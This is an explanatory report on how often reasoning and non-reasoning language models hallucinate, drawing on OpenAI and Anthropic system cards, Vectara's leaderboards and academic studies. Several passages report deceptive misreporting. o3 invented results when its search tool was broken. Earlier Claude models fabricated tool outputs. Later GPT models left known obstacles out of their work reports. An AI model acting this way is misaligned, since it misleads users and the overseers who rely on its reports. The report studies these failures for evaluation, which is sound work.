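OpenAI reports that o3's FActScore error rate fell from 24.2% to 5.7% when it could search the web, and o4-mini's fell from 37.7% to 5.1%. The prompts and grader were the same, so browsing probably caused the drops. Even with web access, o3 was only about as accurate per claim as GPT-4o was without it.

Browsing helped much less with broad explanations. On LongFact-Concepts, o3's rate went from 5.9% to 4.5%, and o4-mini's rose from 2.3% to 3.1%. That rise could be noise, or the models may have made more specific claims when they had web pages to draw on. Search may also be less useful for explaining a general idea than for finding someone's date of birth.

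OpenAI gives no browsing results on these prompts for GPT-4o or gpt-5-main, so the chart can't show whether o3 with web access beats a non-reasoning model with web access.

These figures also apply only when the search tool works. OpenAI had found that earlier models would make up information when a tool was unreliable, so in another test it disabled the browsing tool or made it return error codes. It rated 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% of gpt-5-thinking's. OpenAI calls this deception because the model misrepresents what it has done, but a user would get invented information whatever it is called. OpenAI says it trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks with broken tools and rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish them.

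### Ordinary ChatGPT conversations

For its other test, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and left browsing on. A model grader with web access looked for major and minor errors in each response. OpenAI reports the share of claims that were wrong, the share of responses with at least one major error, and the average number of correct claims per response. The last column of the table shows the number of wrong claims per response, estimated from the other figures. It is approximate because it assumes that OpenAI pooled the claims from all responses before calculating the share that were wrong.

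| Model | Reasoning model? | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Wrong claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| o3 | yes | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-main | no | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| gpt-5-thinking | yes | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |

o3 and GPT-4o were nearly tied on errors per claim. o3 did make more claims, as OpenAI had said, but only about 13% more. It therefore made slightly more wrong claims per response, and slightly more of its responses contained a major error. A user would also have got about one more correct claim per response from o3. Without knowing how many conversations OpenAI sampled, it would be unwise to read much into any of these differences.

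So GPT-4o and o3 can have about the same error rate or differ fourfold, depending on the test. The tests differed in both their questions and their access to the web, and OpenAI's results can't fully separate the two effects. Browsing probably explains much of the change, since it removed about three quarters of o3's errors on biographies. But the questions must matter too, because GPT-4o was wrong on 5.6% of its claims in biographies without browsing and on 12.9% in ordinary conversations with browsing. Everyday questions may be harder to answer accurately than requests for biographies, and the grader used for chat traffic may also be stricter.

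A developer who used o3 without search to write about people would have seen far more errors than with GPT-4o, but someone asking ordinary questions in ChatGPT would probably not have noticed a difference.

gpt-5-thinking did better than gpt-5-main in both respects, with less than half the error rate and more correct claims per response. Its improvement over o3 is also hard to put down to caution. Wrong claims per response fell by about 70% while correct claims fell by only 6%. Responses with a major error fell even further, by 78%, so the remaining errors were either milder or concentrated in fewer responses.

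The improvement from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main is less clear. OpenAI emphasizes that gpt-5-main had 44% fewer responses with a major error, but its error rate per claim was only 26% lower. It also made fewer claims, so each response had fewer chances to contain a major error.

### How reliable are the graders?

To check the grader it used on chat traffic, OpenAI had human reviewers judge claims that the grader had extracted from responses. Their verdicts matched the grader's 75% of the time. OpenAI then examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify errors that the reviewers had missed.

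It's hard to turn the 25% disagreement between the grader and human reviewers into a margin of error. On ChatGPT traffic, the grader marked between 4.5% and 12.9% of each model's claims as wrong. If it marked 10% of a typical sample wrong and the reviewers, who tend to miss errors, marked fewer, they would disagree on less than 20% of the claims even if they never flagged the same one. Disagreement on 25% suggests that OpenAI's sample contained unusually many doubtful claims, but OpenAI doesn't say how it chose them.

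If the grader makes the same kinds of mistake with every model, its errors shouldn't change the ranking. They might make the gaps look smaller, because rejecting some true claims adds a similar amount to each model's rate. The grader can't have rejected many true claims on LongFact-Concepts, where the lowest rate was 0.6%.

On LongFact and FActScore, o3 graded its own answers and those of other OpenAI models. A grader that makes the same factual errors as a model might mark its false claims as true, although searching the web should reduce this problem. Such grading mistakes would raise o3's score, so they can't explain why o3 did worse than GPT-4o. The results for the GPT-5 models are more open to doubt. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used a similar grader during training, but if it did, the models could have learned to write claims that o3 tends to mark as true.

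### OpenAI's tests since GPT-5

OpenAI still publishes factuality results, but it has changed the tests and mostly compares each model with its predecessor. These later figures are better evidence about whether reasoning models have improved than about how they compare with non-reasoning models.

OpenAI released instant and thinking versions of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and described them in *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). According to Aigazine, OpenAI tested three generations of thinking models on prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations. The share of wrong claims rose from 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking to 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell to 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of responses with a major error also rose, from 7.3% to 8.8%, then fell to 5.8%.

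The December rates aren't comparable with the August ones. In August, gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% of claims wrong, and 4.8% of its responses had a major error. In December, the same model's claim error rate was only a quarter as high, but more of its responses had a major error. The test or the grading had probably changed, so comparing GPT-5.2's 0.8% with o3's 12.7% would greatly overstate the progress.

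When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, it claimed "significant improvements in factuality across the board," The Verge reported in *OpenAI claims ChatGPT’s new default model hallucinates way less* (May 2026).

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI removed identifying details, gave the conversations to its newer models, and measured how often a model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often. Larger models tended to do better than smaller ones.

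OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to hallucination and don't represent average traffic. The selection also skews comparisons between models, because every conversation was included for an error that an earlier model made. Answers vary from one attempt to the next, so even that earlier model would avoid some of those errors if asked again. A new model therefore has an advantage over any model whose mistakes helped build the test, much as SimpleQA's filter probably counts against GPT-4o. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the flagged errors came from GPT-5.5, so a slight improvement over it is weak evidence that a new model hallucinates less.

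The same card includes a test on more ordinary conversations. OpenAI took past ChatGPT exchanges, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the final response and used another model to label problems. Concealed uncertainty fell by 10% compared with GPT-5.5, and misrepresentation of completed work fell by about 30%. OpenAI also refers to increases, apparently including one in fabricated facts, but plays them down because the overall rate is very low and its judge for that category is imprecise. The category may be narrower than ordinary factual error, since OpenAI treats it as a form of misalignment. The apparent increase is still a reason not to assume that every kind of hallucination fell.

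OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in August. By its own measurement, responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant, according to van Weelie (2026), in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*. But OpenAI had also tuned the update to give shorter, more direct answers, which would reduce this rate even if each claim were no more reliable. If a response makes $n$ independent claims and each is wrong with probability $p$, the chance of at least one error is

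$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, a response with ten claims has a 40% chance of containing an error, and one with five claims has a 23% chance. Halving the length would therefore cut the share of responses with errors by more than 40%, even if individual claims were no more accurate. A fall of 68% probably includes some real improvement, but the error rate per claim is needed to measure how much.

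OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, used the user-flagged conversations again. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The difference was largest at very low reasoning settings, where the model does little thinking before it answers. If this difference is measured in percentage points, extra reasoning must reduce Sol's errors by more than it reduces Astra's, or increase them by less. Astra's advantage therefore doesn't depend on thinking for longer, but this result alone doesn't show whether reasoning helps either model.

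OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* extends the claim of better factuality to two cheaper models that OpenAI trained with similar methods. The October update to the models' card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), keeps the user-flagged test.

### False claims about the model itself

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists hallucination rates of 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.2% for Astra under alignment, from an "internal hallucination benchmark". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) also reported the drop.

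In the same announcement, OpenAI describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. The 12.2% and 4.2% figures almost certainly come from this test, since one is about three times the other. A model would fail it by, for example, claiming access to a tool it doesn't have. The drop is a real improvement in honesty, but it is not evidence that Astra gets fewer facts wrong about the world; that evidence comes from the user-flagged conversations.

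Anthropic reports the two kinds of error separately. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a set of 500 prompts that ask for work, such as running code or reading a file, that requires tools the model doesn't have. Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating on 84.8% of them, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35.1% for the older Opus 4.5. Earlier Claude models often invented a tool's output as if the tool had run. Haiku 4.5 did best among those earlier models, at 61.8%, but was one of the weakest on factual knowledge, so a model evidently doesn't need to know many facts to do well on this test.

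OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026) lists the card's main safety findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and none of them concerns errors about the world. The closest is that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, but this too is about how honestly a model describes what it has done.

### Anthropic's factual tests

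Anthropic tested Mythos Preview's factual accuracy on short questions without web search, so these tests are closer to SimpleQA than to FActScore. It graded each answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Its main score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so each wrong answer cancels out a correct one.

On 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's own set of difficult questions, Mythos Preview answered 60.1% correctly, was unsure on 12.9% and got the remaining 27% wrong. Opus 4.6 answered 41% correctly. On SimpleQA Verified, the cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, correct answers rose from about 46% for Opus 4.6 to 70.2% for Mythos Preview. These gains show that the newer model knows more, but they don't by themselves show that it gives fewer wrong answers.

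Anthropic also used ECLeKTic, a Google test based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. Its questions about these articles are in 12 languages, so a model often has to recall a fact in a different language from the one it learned it in. Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of the questions wrong, the lowest rate among the five Claude models tested, and expressed uncertainty on 55.2%.

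Mythos Preview's tendency to abstain therefore varied greatly between the tests. When it failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 68% of the time on 100Q-Hard but only 18% of the time on ECLeKTic. OpenAI's o3-mini also varied, attempting most of SimpleQA but little of PersonQA. For both models, the abstention rate on one set of questions was a poor guide to the rate on another.

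## Summarizing a supplied document: DeepSeek-R1 and the Vectara leaderboard

Unlike OpenAI's factuality tests, which check answers against facts about the world, a summarization test checks a summary against a supplied document. In early 2025, before OpenAI published its results for o3, Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reported that R1 wrote summaries with unsupported claims almost four times as often as V3.

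Vectara sells software for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents that a search system has found. It also sells one tool that detects hallucinations and another that corrects them, so it benefits if customers believe that hallucinations are common and that its detector catches them.

### How the test works

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, describe the original version of the leaderboard, which Vectara launched in 2023. (Several of them work at Vectara.) The test has three steps:

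1. The model receives an article and writes a short summary, with instructions to use only what the article contains.
2. A classifier called HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, compares the summary with the article and gives a score from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (fully supported).
3. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries below that cutoff.

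HHEM is a language model that Vectara trained only for this job. The open version has about 110 million parameters, far fewer than the models it evaluates. HHEM has no web access and doesn't check whether a statement is true.

Refusals don't count towards the rate, so it resembles errors per attempt. But each summary is scored as a whole, so an otherwise accurate summary can fail because of one unsupported word, and a summary with six invented claims counts only once.

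The original set had about 1,000 articles from sources such as BBC News, CNN and Wikipedia. The median length was about 217 words, and a quarter of the articles had 42 words or fewer, which leaves little to condense.

### R1 and V3

HHEM measured a hallucination rate of 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3. As a cross-check, Vectara also graded the summaries with the method from Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, which uses several large language models to judge whether the document supports the response. Vectara reported results for three pairs of judges drawn from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

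Vectara's follow-up post, *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, added pairs from Google and Alibaba. The table gives the percentage of summaries with a hallucination, with the non-reasoning model first in each pair.

| Models | HHEM | FACTS judges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 3.9 / 14.3 | 2.0–3.0 / 3.1–4.4 |
| GPT-4o / o1 | 1.5 / 2.4 | 1.4–1.9 / 0.9–1.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.3 / 1.8 | – |
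| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct / QwQ-32B-Preview | 3.0 / 16.1 | – |

The reasoning model scored worse on HHEM in all four pairs. But the gaps for OpenAI and Google are five to nine summaries per 1,000, and the FACTS judges ranked o1 ahead of GPT-4o. Vectara concluded at the time that it was too early to say whether reasoning models in general were less faithful.

R1 hallucinated more than V3 whichever judges Vectara used, but the size of the gap varied. HHEM flagged about 100 more summaries per 1,000 for R1 than for V3, while the three pairs of FACTS judges flagged only 11 to 14 more. Chance could account for a good part of a gap that small. The agreement between the three pairs doesn't add much evidence, because any two of them share a judge.

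The typical R1 summary was fine, with a median HHEM score of 0.91 compared with 0.93 for V3, but R1's mean was much lower (0.82 compared with 0.92). The summaries that failed seem to have scored well below the cutoff. If the 85.7% of R1's summaries that passed averaged about 0.91, the rest must have averaged about 0.28. This suggests that R1 didn't write many borderline summaries, contrary to Vectara's guess, and that the result probably doesn't depend on the exact cutoff.

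### True additions that count as errors

In a follow-up post, Vectara examined R1's errors. One passage in the test consists of the title *Weekly Idol* and a sentence naming the comedian and the rapper who host the show. R1's summary called it a South Korean television show. That's true, but the passage doesn't give the show's nationality, so the summary counts as a hallucination.

The same statement would help R1 on a test of factual recall. "South Korea" would be the right answer to a SimpleQA question about which country *Weekly Idol* comes from, and including the statement in a long answer graded against the web would lower the error rate.

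Vectara calls this habit "overhelping". In other summaries, R1 described the film *Rio* as animated and supplied the name COVID-19 for a disease that the article left unnamed. Another article said police had found plants in an "elaborate grow house", and R1 called it a cannabis grow house. Vectara says this was also correct, but the example shows why someone might want the strict rule. R1 presented a likely inference as part of the report. A reader who sees only the summary can't tell which details came from the document, and the next inference could be wrong.

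To find out how common these additions were, Vectara sampled 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged one model's summary but not the other's. Five people reviewed the 100 summaries and called a hallucination benign if the article didn't support it but general knowledge or common sense did.

The annotators found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. Of these, 33 of R1's and seven of V3's were benign, which leaves 13 summaries with more serious hallucinations for R1 and 12 for V3. Vectara warns that its way of choosing articles may have inflated R1's share of benign errors, so these similar counts don't prove that the two models make serious errors equally often across the whole test. Still, they suggest that benign hallucinations make up much of the difference between R1's 14.3% and V3's 3.9%.

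HHEM also seems to have missed a larger share of V3's hallucinations than of R1's. It agreed with the annotators on 88% of R1's summaries but only 70% of V3's. Since HHEM had flagged exactly one summary in each pair, these figures are consistent only if it flagged between four and ten of V3's summaries and missed at least 12 of the 19 in which people found a hallucination. By the same arithmetic, it missed at most six of R1's 46. V3's true hallucination rate on the full test is therefore probably higher than 3.9%, but it's hard to say by how much, because articles on which the two models' results differ may be unusually difficult.

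The additions also help explain why HHEM and the FACTS judges disagreed about the size of the gap. When Vectara gave the 50 R1 summaries to a language model with a prompt like the one FACTS uses, the model's verdicts matched the annotators' only 17% of the time, because it did not flag most of the benign additions. Telling it to check one sentence at a time raised agreement to 78%, although agreement on V3's summaries fell from 67% to 62%.

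Vectara took this as a reason to prefer HHEM to language-model judges. That's reasonable for anyone who wants to catch every addition, but the 88% is less impressive than it looks because the annotators found hallucinations in 46 of the 50 R1 summaries. A judge that flagged every summary would have scored 92%.

### Did R1's reasoning cause the errors?

Vectara tested this by giving R1's chain of thought for each article to V3 and asking V3 to write the summary. If R1's thinking introduced the unsupported details, V3 should have picked up at least some of them. But V3's hallucination rate was 3.3%, slightly lower than its usual 3.9%. When Vectara instead told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5%.

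Vectara concluded that reasoning was not the main cause of R1's problem and suggested that something in R1's training might be. The experiment is evidence against the idea that the content of R1's reasoning caused the problem. It is weaker evidence about reasoning training, because V3 had never been through R1's training and may have ignored anything in R1's reasoning that went beyond the article. R1's training could have made it more likely to add details to the final summary, regardless of what it wrote in its reasoning.

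Nor can the comparison of R1 with V3 settle whether the reasoning part of that training was responsible, since DeepSeek also trained R1 to be helpful, and a helpful model might well add that a show is South Korean. (R1 and V3 also compare differently on factual questions, which the next section covers.)

### Reasoning models that scored well

Other reasoning models did very well on the same leaderboard. In August 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* listed o3-mini, run at its high reasoning setting, with a hallucination rate of 0.8%. That was about half of GPT-4o's 1.5% and almost level with the 0.7% of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a non-reasoning model. Yet o3-mini got 80% of SimpleQA wrong. It could evidently stick to a document despite knowing rather little, so a model's closed-book error rate is a poor guide to how faithfully it summarizes.

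How much the differences between such low rates mean depends on how accurately HHEM detects hallucinations. Tamber and colleagues tested it on four sets of summaries that people had already checked. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector flags and the share of good summaries that it passes. Random guessing scores 50%. HHEM averaged 65.8% when it judged whole summaries, as it does on the leaderboard. Large language models did better, but the best combination of model and prompt still averaged 77.4%.

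HHEM's worst result was 52.6%, on FaithBench, a set of articles from Vectara's own leaderboard with summaries by ten models. The test is somewhat unfair because FaithBench selected articles on which several detectors, including HHEM, had disagreed.

A detector this inaccurate can still produce a hallucination rate below 1% if it rarely raises false alarms but misses many real hallucinations. That seems to be roughly what happened with o3-mini, based on later results from a more accurate judge.

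### Mazur's test

Lech Mazur's *confabulations* benchmark, which he publishes on GitHub, tests models with questions about a text instead of asking for summaries. Language models suggested the initial questions, and Mazur kept only 201 after checking by hand that the texts didn't answer them. A model confabulates if it answers one of these. Since a model could get a perfect score by refusing to answer anything, he also asks questions that the texts do answer and records how often each model fails to respond.

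R1 confabulated less than V3 on this test, the opposite of Vectara's ranking. o1 confabulated less than R1, but R1 answered more of the questions that had answers.

Mazur also criticizes a popular leaderboard that uses a model to grade summaries, evidently Vectara's. He found that this approach had a very high error rate and gave different rankings from his own, and he calls it potentially very misleading. Tamber and colleagues' measurements support his claim about the error rate. The difference in rankings is weaker evidence against the leaderboard, because the two tests measure different things. R1 could be good at detecting when a text doesn't answer a direct question and still add a show's nationality unprompted. Both results would then be right, and R1's problem would be adding unrequested information, which Mazur's questions give it little opportunity to do.

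### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues built a new judge, FaithJudge, to address HHEM's weaknesses. It uses articles for which people have already marked the hallucinations in several models' summaries. To grade a new summary of one of these articles, FaithJudge gives a language model the article, the older summaries, and the annotators' notes on which passages were unsupported and how serious each problem was. The language model can then check the new summary for mistakes that other models made on the same article. The main limitation is that FaithJudge works only on articles that people have annotated.

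Tamber and colleagues tested FaithJudge on FaithBench by hiding the annotations for one summary at a time and showing the judge the annotations for the other nine. With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84%, compared with 68.8% for the best earlier method. Its ranking of the ten models was also closer to the human annotators' ranking, with six of the 45 pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with 16 for the HHEM leaderboard.

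These accuracy figures leave out benign additions. FaithJudge flagged 81% of the summaries with clearly unwanted hallucinations, but only 40% (34 of 84) of those with benign ones. It would therefore miss many of the additions that gave R1 its bad score on the original leaderboard.

The FaithJudge leaderboard covers 511 tasks: summarizing articles, answering questions from supplied passages, and describing businesses from structured data. Its rates are much higher than HHEM's, partly because its creators deliberately chose difficult material. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists these results, among others:

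| Model | Reasoning model? | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | yes | 9.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 11.9% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 11.9% |
| o3-mini, high setting | yes | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | no | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 16.4% |

The three best models on this list, including R1, are reasoning models. R1's result isn't directly comparable with the 14.3% from January, because DeepSeek had since updated R1 and the poster doesn't include V3. But a judge that doesn't count most benign additions as hallucinations would likely give R1 a lower hallucination rate than HHEM does.

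o3-mini's rate should be read with some care, because o3-mini was also the judge. When Tamber and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash do the judging, o3-mini's results looked slightly better relative to Gemini's, so there's no sign that it was favoring itself. Most of its lead over GPT-4o came from the descriptions of businesses, where it hallucinated in 18 of 150 and GPT-4o in 30. On article summaries alone the gap was smaller, at 37 of 222 compared with 44.

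These results also suggest that 0.8% was far too low for o3-mini. On the original leaderboard of about 1,000 articles, that rate corresponds to about eight bad summaries. FaithJudge flagged 25 on 72 FaithBench articles, all of which came from that leaderboard. It wrongly flags about 13% of good summaries, but that would explain at most about nine of the 25.

### Longer documents

By late 2025, so many models had very low hallucination rates that the original leaderboard no longer separated them well. Vectara replaced it with a harder one. Its test set has over 7,700 articles on subjects including law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words). About half are technically complex. One, for example, is an extract from a chip's reference manual on how the device starts up.

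The new instructions are also stricter. The model must not infer anything or use its own knowledge, and it must keep the summary under a fifth of the original's length. An addition like "South Korean" therefore clearly breaks the instructions. Vectara still grades the summaries with HHEM, but now uses the commercial version.

Rates rose for all models and were higher for longer and more complex articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that doesn't think by default, had the lowest rate at launch, 3.3%. DeepSeek-V3.2 and models from Mistral and IBM were close behind. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its strongest reasoning model, had a rate of 13.6% and ranked outside the top 25. Vectara also named Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as thinking models with rates above 10%.

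With this many articles, chance can't explain the difference between 3.3% and 13.6%. The results are stronger evidence of a general pattern than the original R1 finding, because they include reasoning models from five companies. But most of these comparisons are between unrelated models that differ in size and training. R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are the closest to a matched pair, but V3.2 is a much later model that can run with or without thinking.

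Because HHEM can flag benign additions as hallucinations, the high rates could mean either that strong reasoning models misreport long documents or that they add correct background that the instructions forbid. Vectara didn't publish a human review of the new summaries like the one it published for R1. Both are failures for a company that needs every statement to come from the document, but someone who just wants an accurate summary would mind misreporting much more.

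### An independent comparison

In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) got a more favorable result for reasoning models. They compared o1, o3 and GPT-5 with the non-reasoning GPT-4.1 on 100 documents from each of eight datasets, including news, chat messages, scientific papers and chapters of novels. They also tried eight ways of prompting GPT-4.1 to reason, such as planning the summary first or revising a draft.

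They scored faithfulness with SummaC and AlignScore, two automatic measures of how well a source supports a text. GPT-5 had the highest average on both, and o1 and o3 also did better than GPT-4.1 with the reasoning prompts. The advantage was clearest on long documents. When the prompt simply asked for a summary, GPT-4.1 did about as well as the reasoning models only on short documents.

This seems to conflict with GPT-5's rate of more than 10% on Vectara's new leaderboard. One possible reason is that SummaC works sentence by sentence, so one bad sentence needn't ruin a long summary's score, whereas Vectara counts the whole summary as a hallucination. This difference may affect GPT-5 especially. Human reviewers comparing five of the systems rated GPT-5's summaries the least concise, at 3.17 out of 5, but gave them 4.42 for faithfulness. AlignScore is also no more dependable than HHEM. In Tamber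 and colleagues' tests, its two versions had an average balanced accuracy of 62.1% and 58.3% on whole summaries.

Yuan and Zhang then varied GPT-5's reasoning effort, using one dataset each of how-to articles, scientific papers and tables. GPT-5 was the most faithful model in the study, but both of its faithfulness scores fell as they raised the setting from minimal to high, with AlignScore falling more steeply. The summaries' similarity to human-written ones stayed about the same.

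The same experiment on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no clear trend. On scientific papers, AlignScore rose from 0.88 with no thinking to 0.98 with a budget of 256 tokens, then fell to 0.75 with 1,024. SummaC was highest at 1,024 tokens, where AlignScore was lowest. On news articles, both measures were highest at 256 tokens, although the differences in SummaC were tiny.

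## Open reasoning models compared with the models they were built from

Anyone can download an open model's weights, so outside researchers can run a reasoning model and a non-reasoning relative on the same questions with the same grader. Two groups did this in May 2025 and got different results for DeepSeek-R1. Yao and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore, found that R1 answered more factual questions correctly than DeepSeek-V3. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) found that R1 hallucinated more than V3 on three other tests.

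The two studies' results differ less for smaller models. Both studies included two models distilled from R1 and found that these did worse overall than the non-reasoning models used for comparison.

### Accuracy by training route

Yao and colleagues tested twelve pairs of models on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, an older set of trivia questions that came with Wikipedia excerpts for the model to read. They used TriviaQA's 17,944 validation questions without the excerpts, so the models had to answer from memory. TriviaQA is much easier than SimpleQA. V3 got 77% of TriviaQA right but only 24% of SimpleQA.

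Yao and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning switched on, grade the answers to both tests using SimpleQA's grading instructions. They did not use TriviaQA's original scoring, which requires an exact match with the reference answer and works badly for language models because they can phrase a right answer in many ways. For example, one question asks which country the Malaysian town of Limbang splits in two, and the reference answer is "Abode of Peace", another name for Brunei, so exact matching would mark "Brunei" wrong.

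The table gives the percentage of questions each model got right, with the non-reasoning model first. The third column shows what kind of model served as the baseline.

| Reasoning training | Models | Baseline | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | chat | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | same model | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
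| | GLM-4-9B → GLM-Z1-9B | chat | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-Z1-32B | base | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | base | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | base | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | base | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Distillation alone | Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | base | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
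| | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | base | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | base | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | chat | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | base | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning improved on both tests. The three trained by reinforcement learning alone mostly got worse, and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero gave about two thirds fewer correct answers on TriviaQA than the model it was built from. The five distilled models had mixed results on the individual tests, but all of them had a lower average across the two. R1-Distill-Llama-8B did worst, with its average falling from 35.2% to 25.6%.

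Some of these changes could easily be due to chance, such as GLM-Z1-32B's gain on SimpleQA of about 26 questions out of 4,326. The drops of 16 to 30 points on TriviaQA are too large to be due to chance.

Yao and colleagues conclude that models with both kinds of training tend to hallucinate less than their non-reasoning counterparts, while models with only one kind tend to hallucinate more. But they published only accuracy, which doesn't separate false answers from abstentions. They probably had the data to separate them, because their grader could label an answer "not attempted".

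### Loops, mismatches and misplaced confidence

To find out why some models got worse, Yao and colleagues checked wrong answers from one reasoning model of each type for two faults. In "flaw repetition", the model's reasoning keeps repeating the same mistaken idea in slightly different words. In "think-answer mismatch", the final answer differs from the one the model reached in its reasoning. The researchers used Qwen3-32B to judge whether each wrong answer showed either fault.

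They give an example of each. Asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear, DeepMath-Zero repeated one invented line over and over and never gave an answer. Asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B settled hesitantly on Freddie Keppard in its reasoning, then answered Fred Hager. (Yao and colleagues list Keppard as the correct answer. The famous band of that name was Jelly Roll Morton's, so the reference answer may itself be wrong.)

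Flaw repetition appeared in about 6% of GLM-Z1-32B's wrong answers on both SimpleQA and TriviaQA. The rates were 18% on SimpleQA and 15% on TriviaQA for DeepMath-Zero, and 10% and 18% for a distilled Qwen model. The paper's text and table give different sizes for the distilled model. Mismatches were rarer, at 4% to 5% for DeepMath-Zero and under 2% for the other two models.

Yao and colleagues call these faults important causes of hallucination, but at least three quarters of every model's wrong answers showed neither. DeepMath-Zero failed on 65.6% of TriviaQA questions. If it had correctly answered every question affected by either fault, it would have gained about 12 points, less than the 20 it had lost. The comparison also uses only one model for each type of training, and a judge whose verdicts Yao and colleagues did not compare with those of other judges.

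A loop that never reaches an answer isn't a hallucination in the usual sense either, because the model doesn't present anything false as its answer. But it still lowers accuracy, so part of the drop in the table may come from models that failed to answer at all.

Yao and colleagues also measured calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times and took the share of responses that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence in it. They then calculated the expected calibration error, which in its standard form is

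$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

where each $b$ is a group of questions with similar confidence and $n_b/n$ is its share of all questions. For example, suppose a model gives the same answer eight times out of ten on a group of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The gap for that group is 0.2.

The error fell from 0.146 for GLM-4-32B-Base to 0.120 for GLM-Z1-32B. It rose by 0.042 for DeepMath-Zero, by 0.073 for Qwen3-14B and by 0.015 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. This matters for abstention because when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, there is less sign that it doesn't know. But the differences between types of training are not large. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ended up at 0.127, close to GLM-Z1-32B's 0.120, although its error had risen and GLM-Z1-32B's had fallen.

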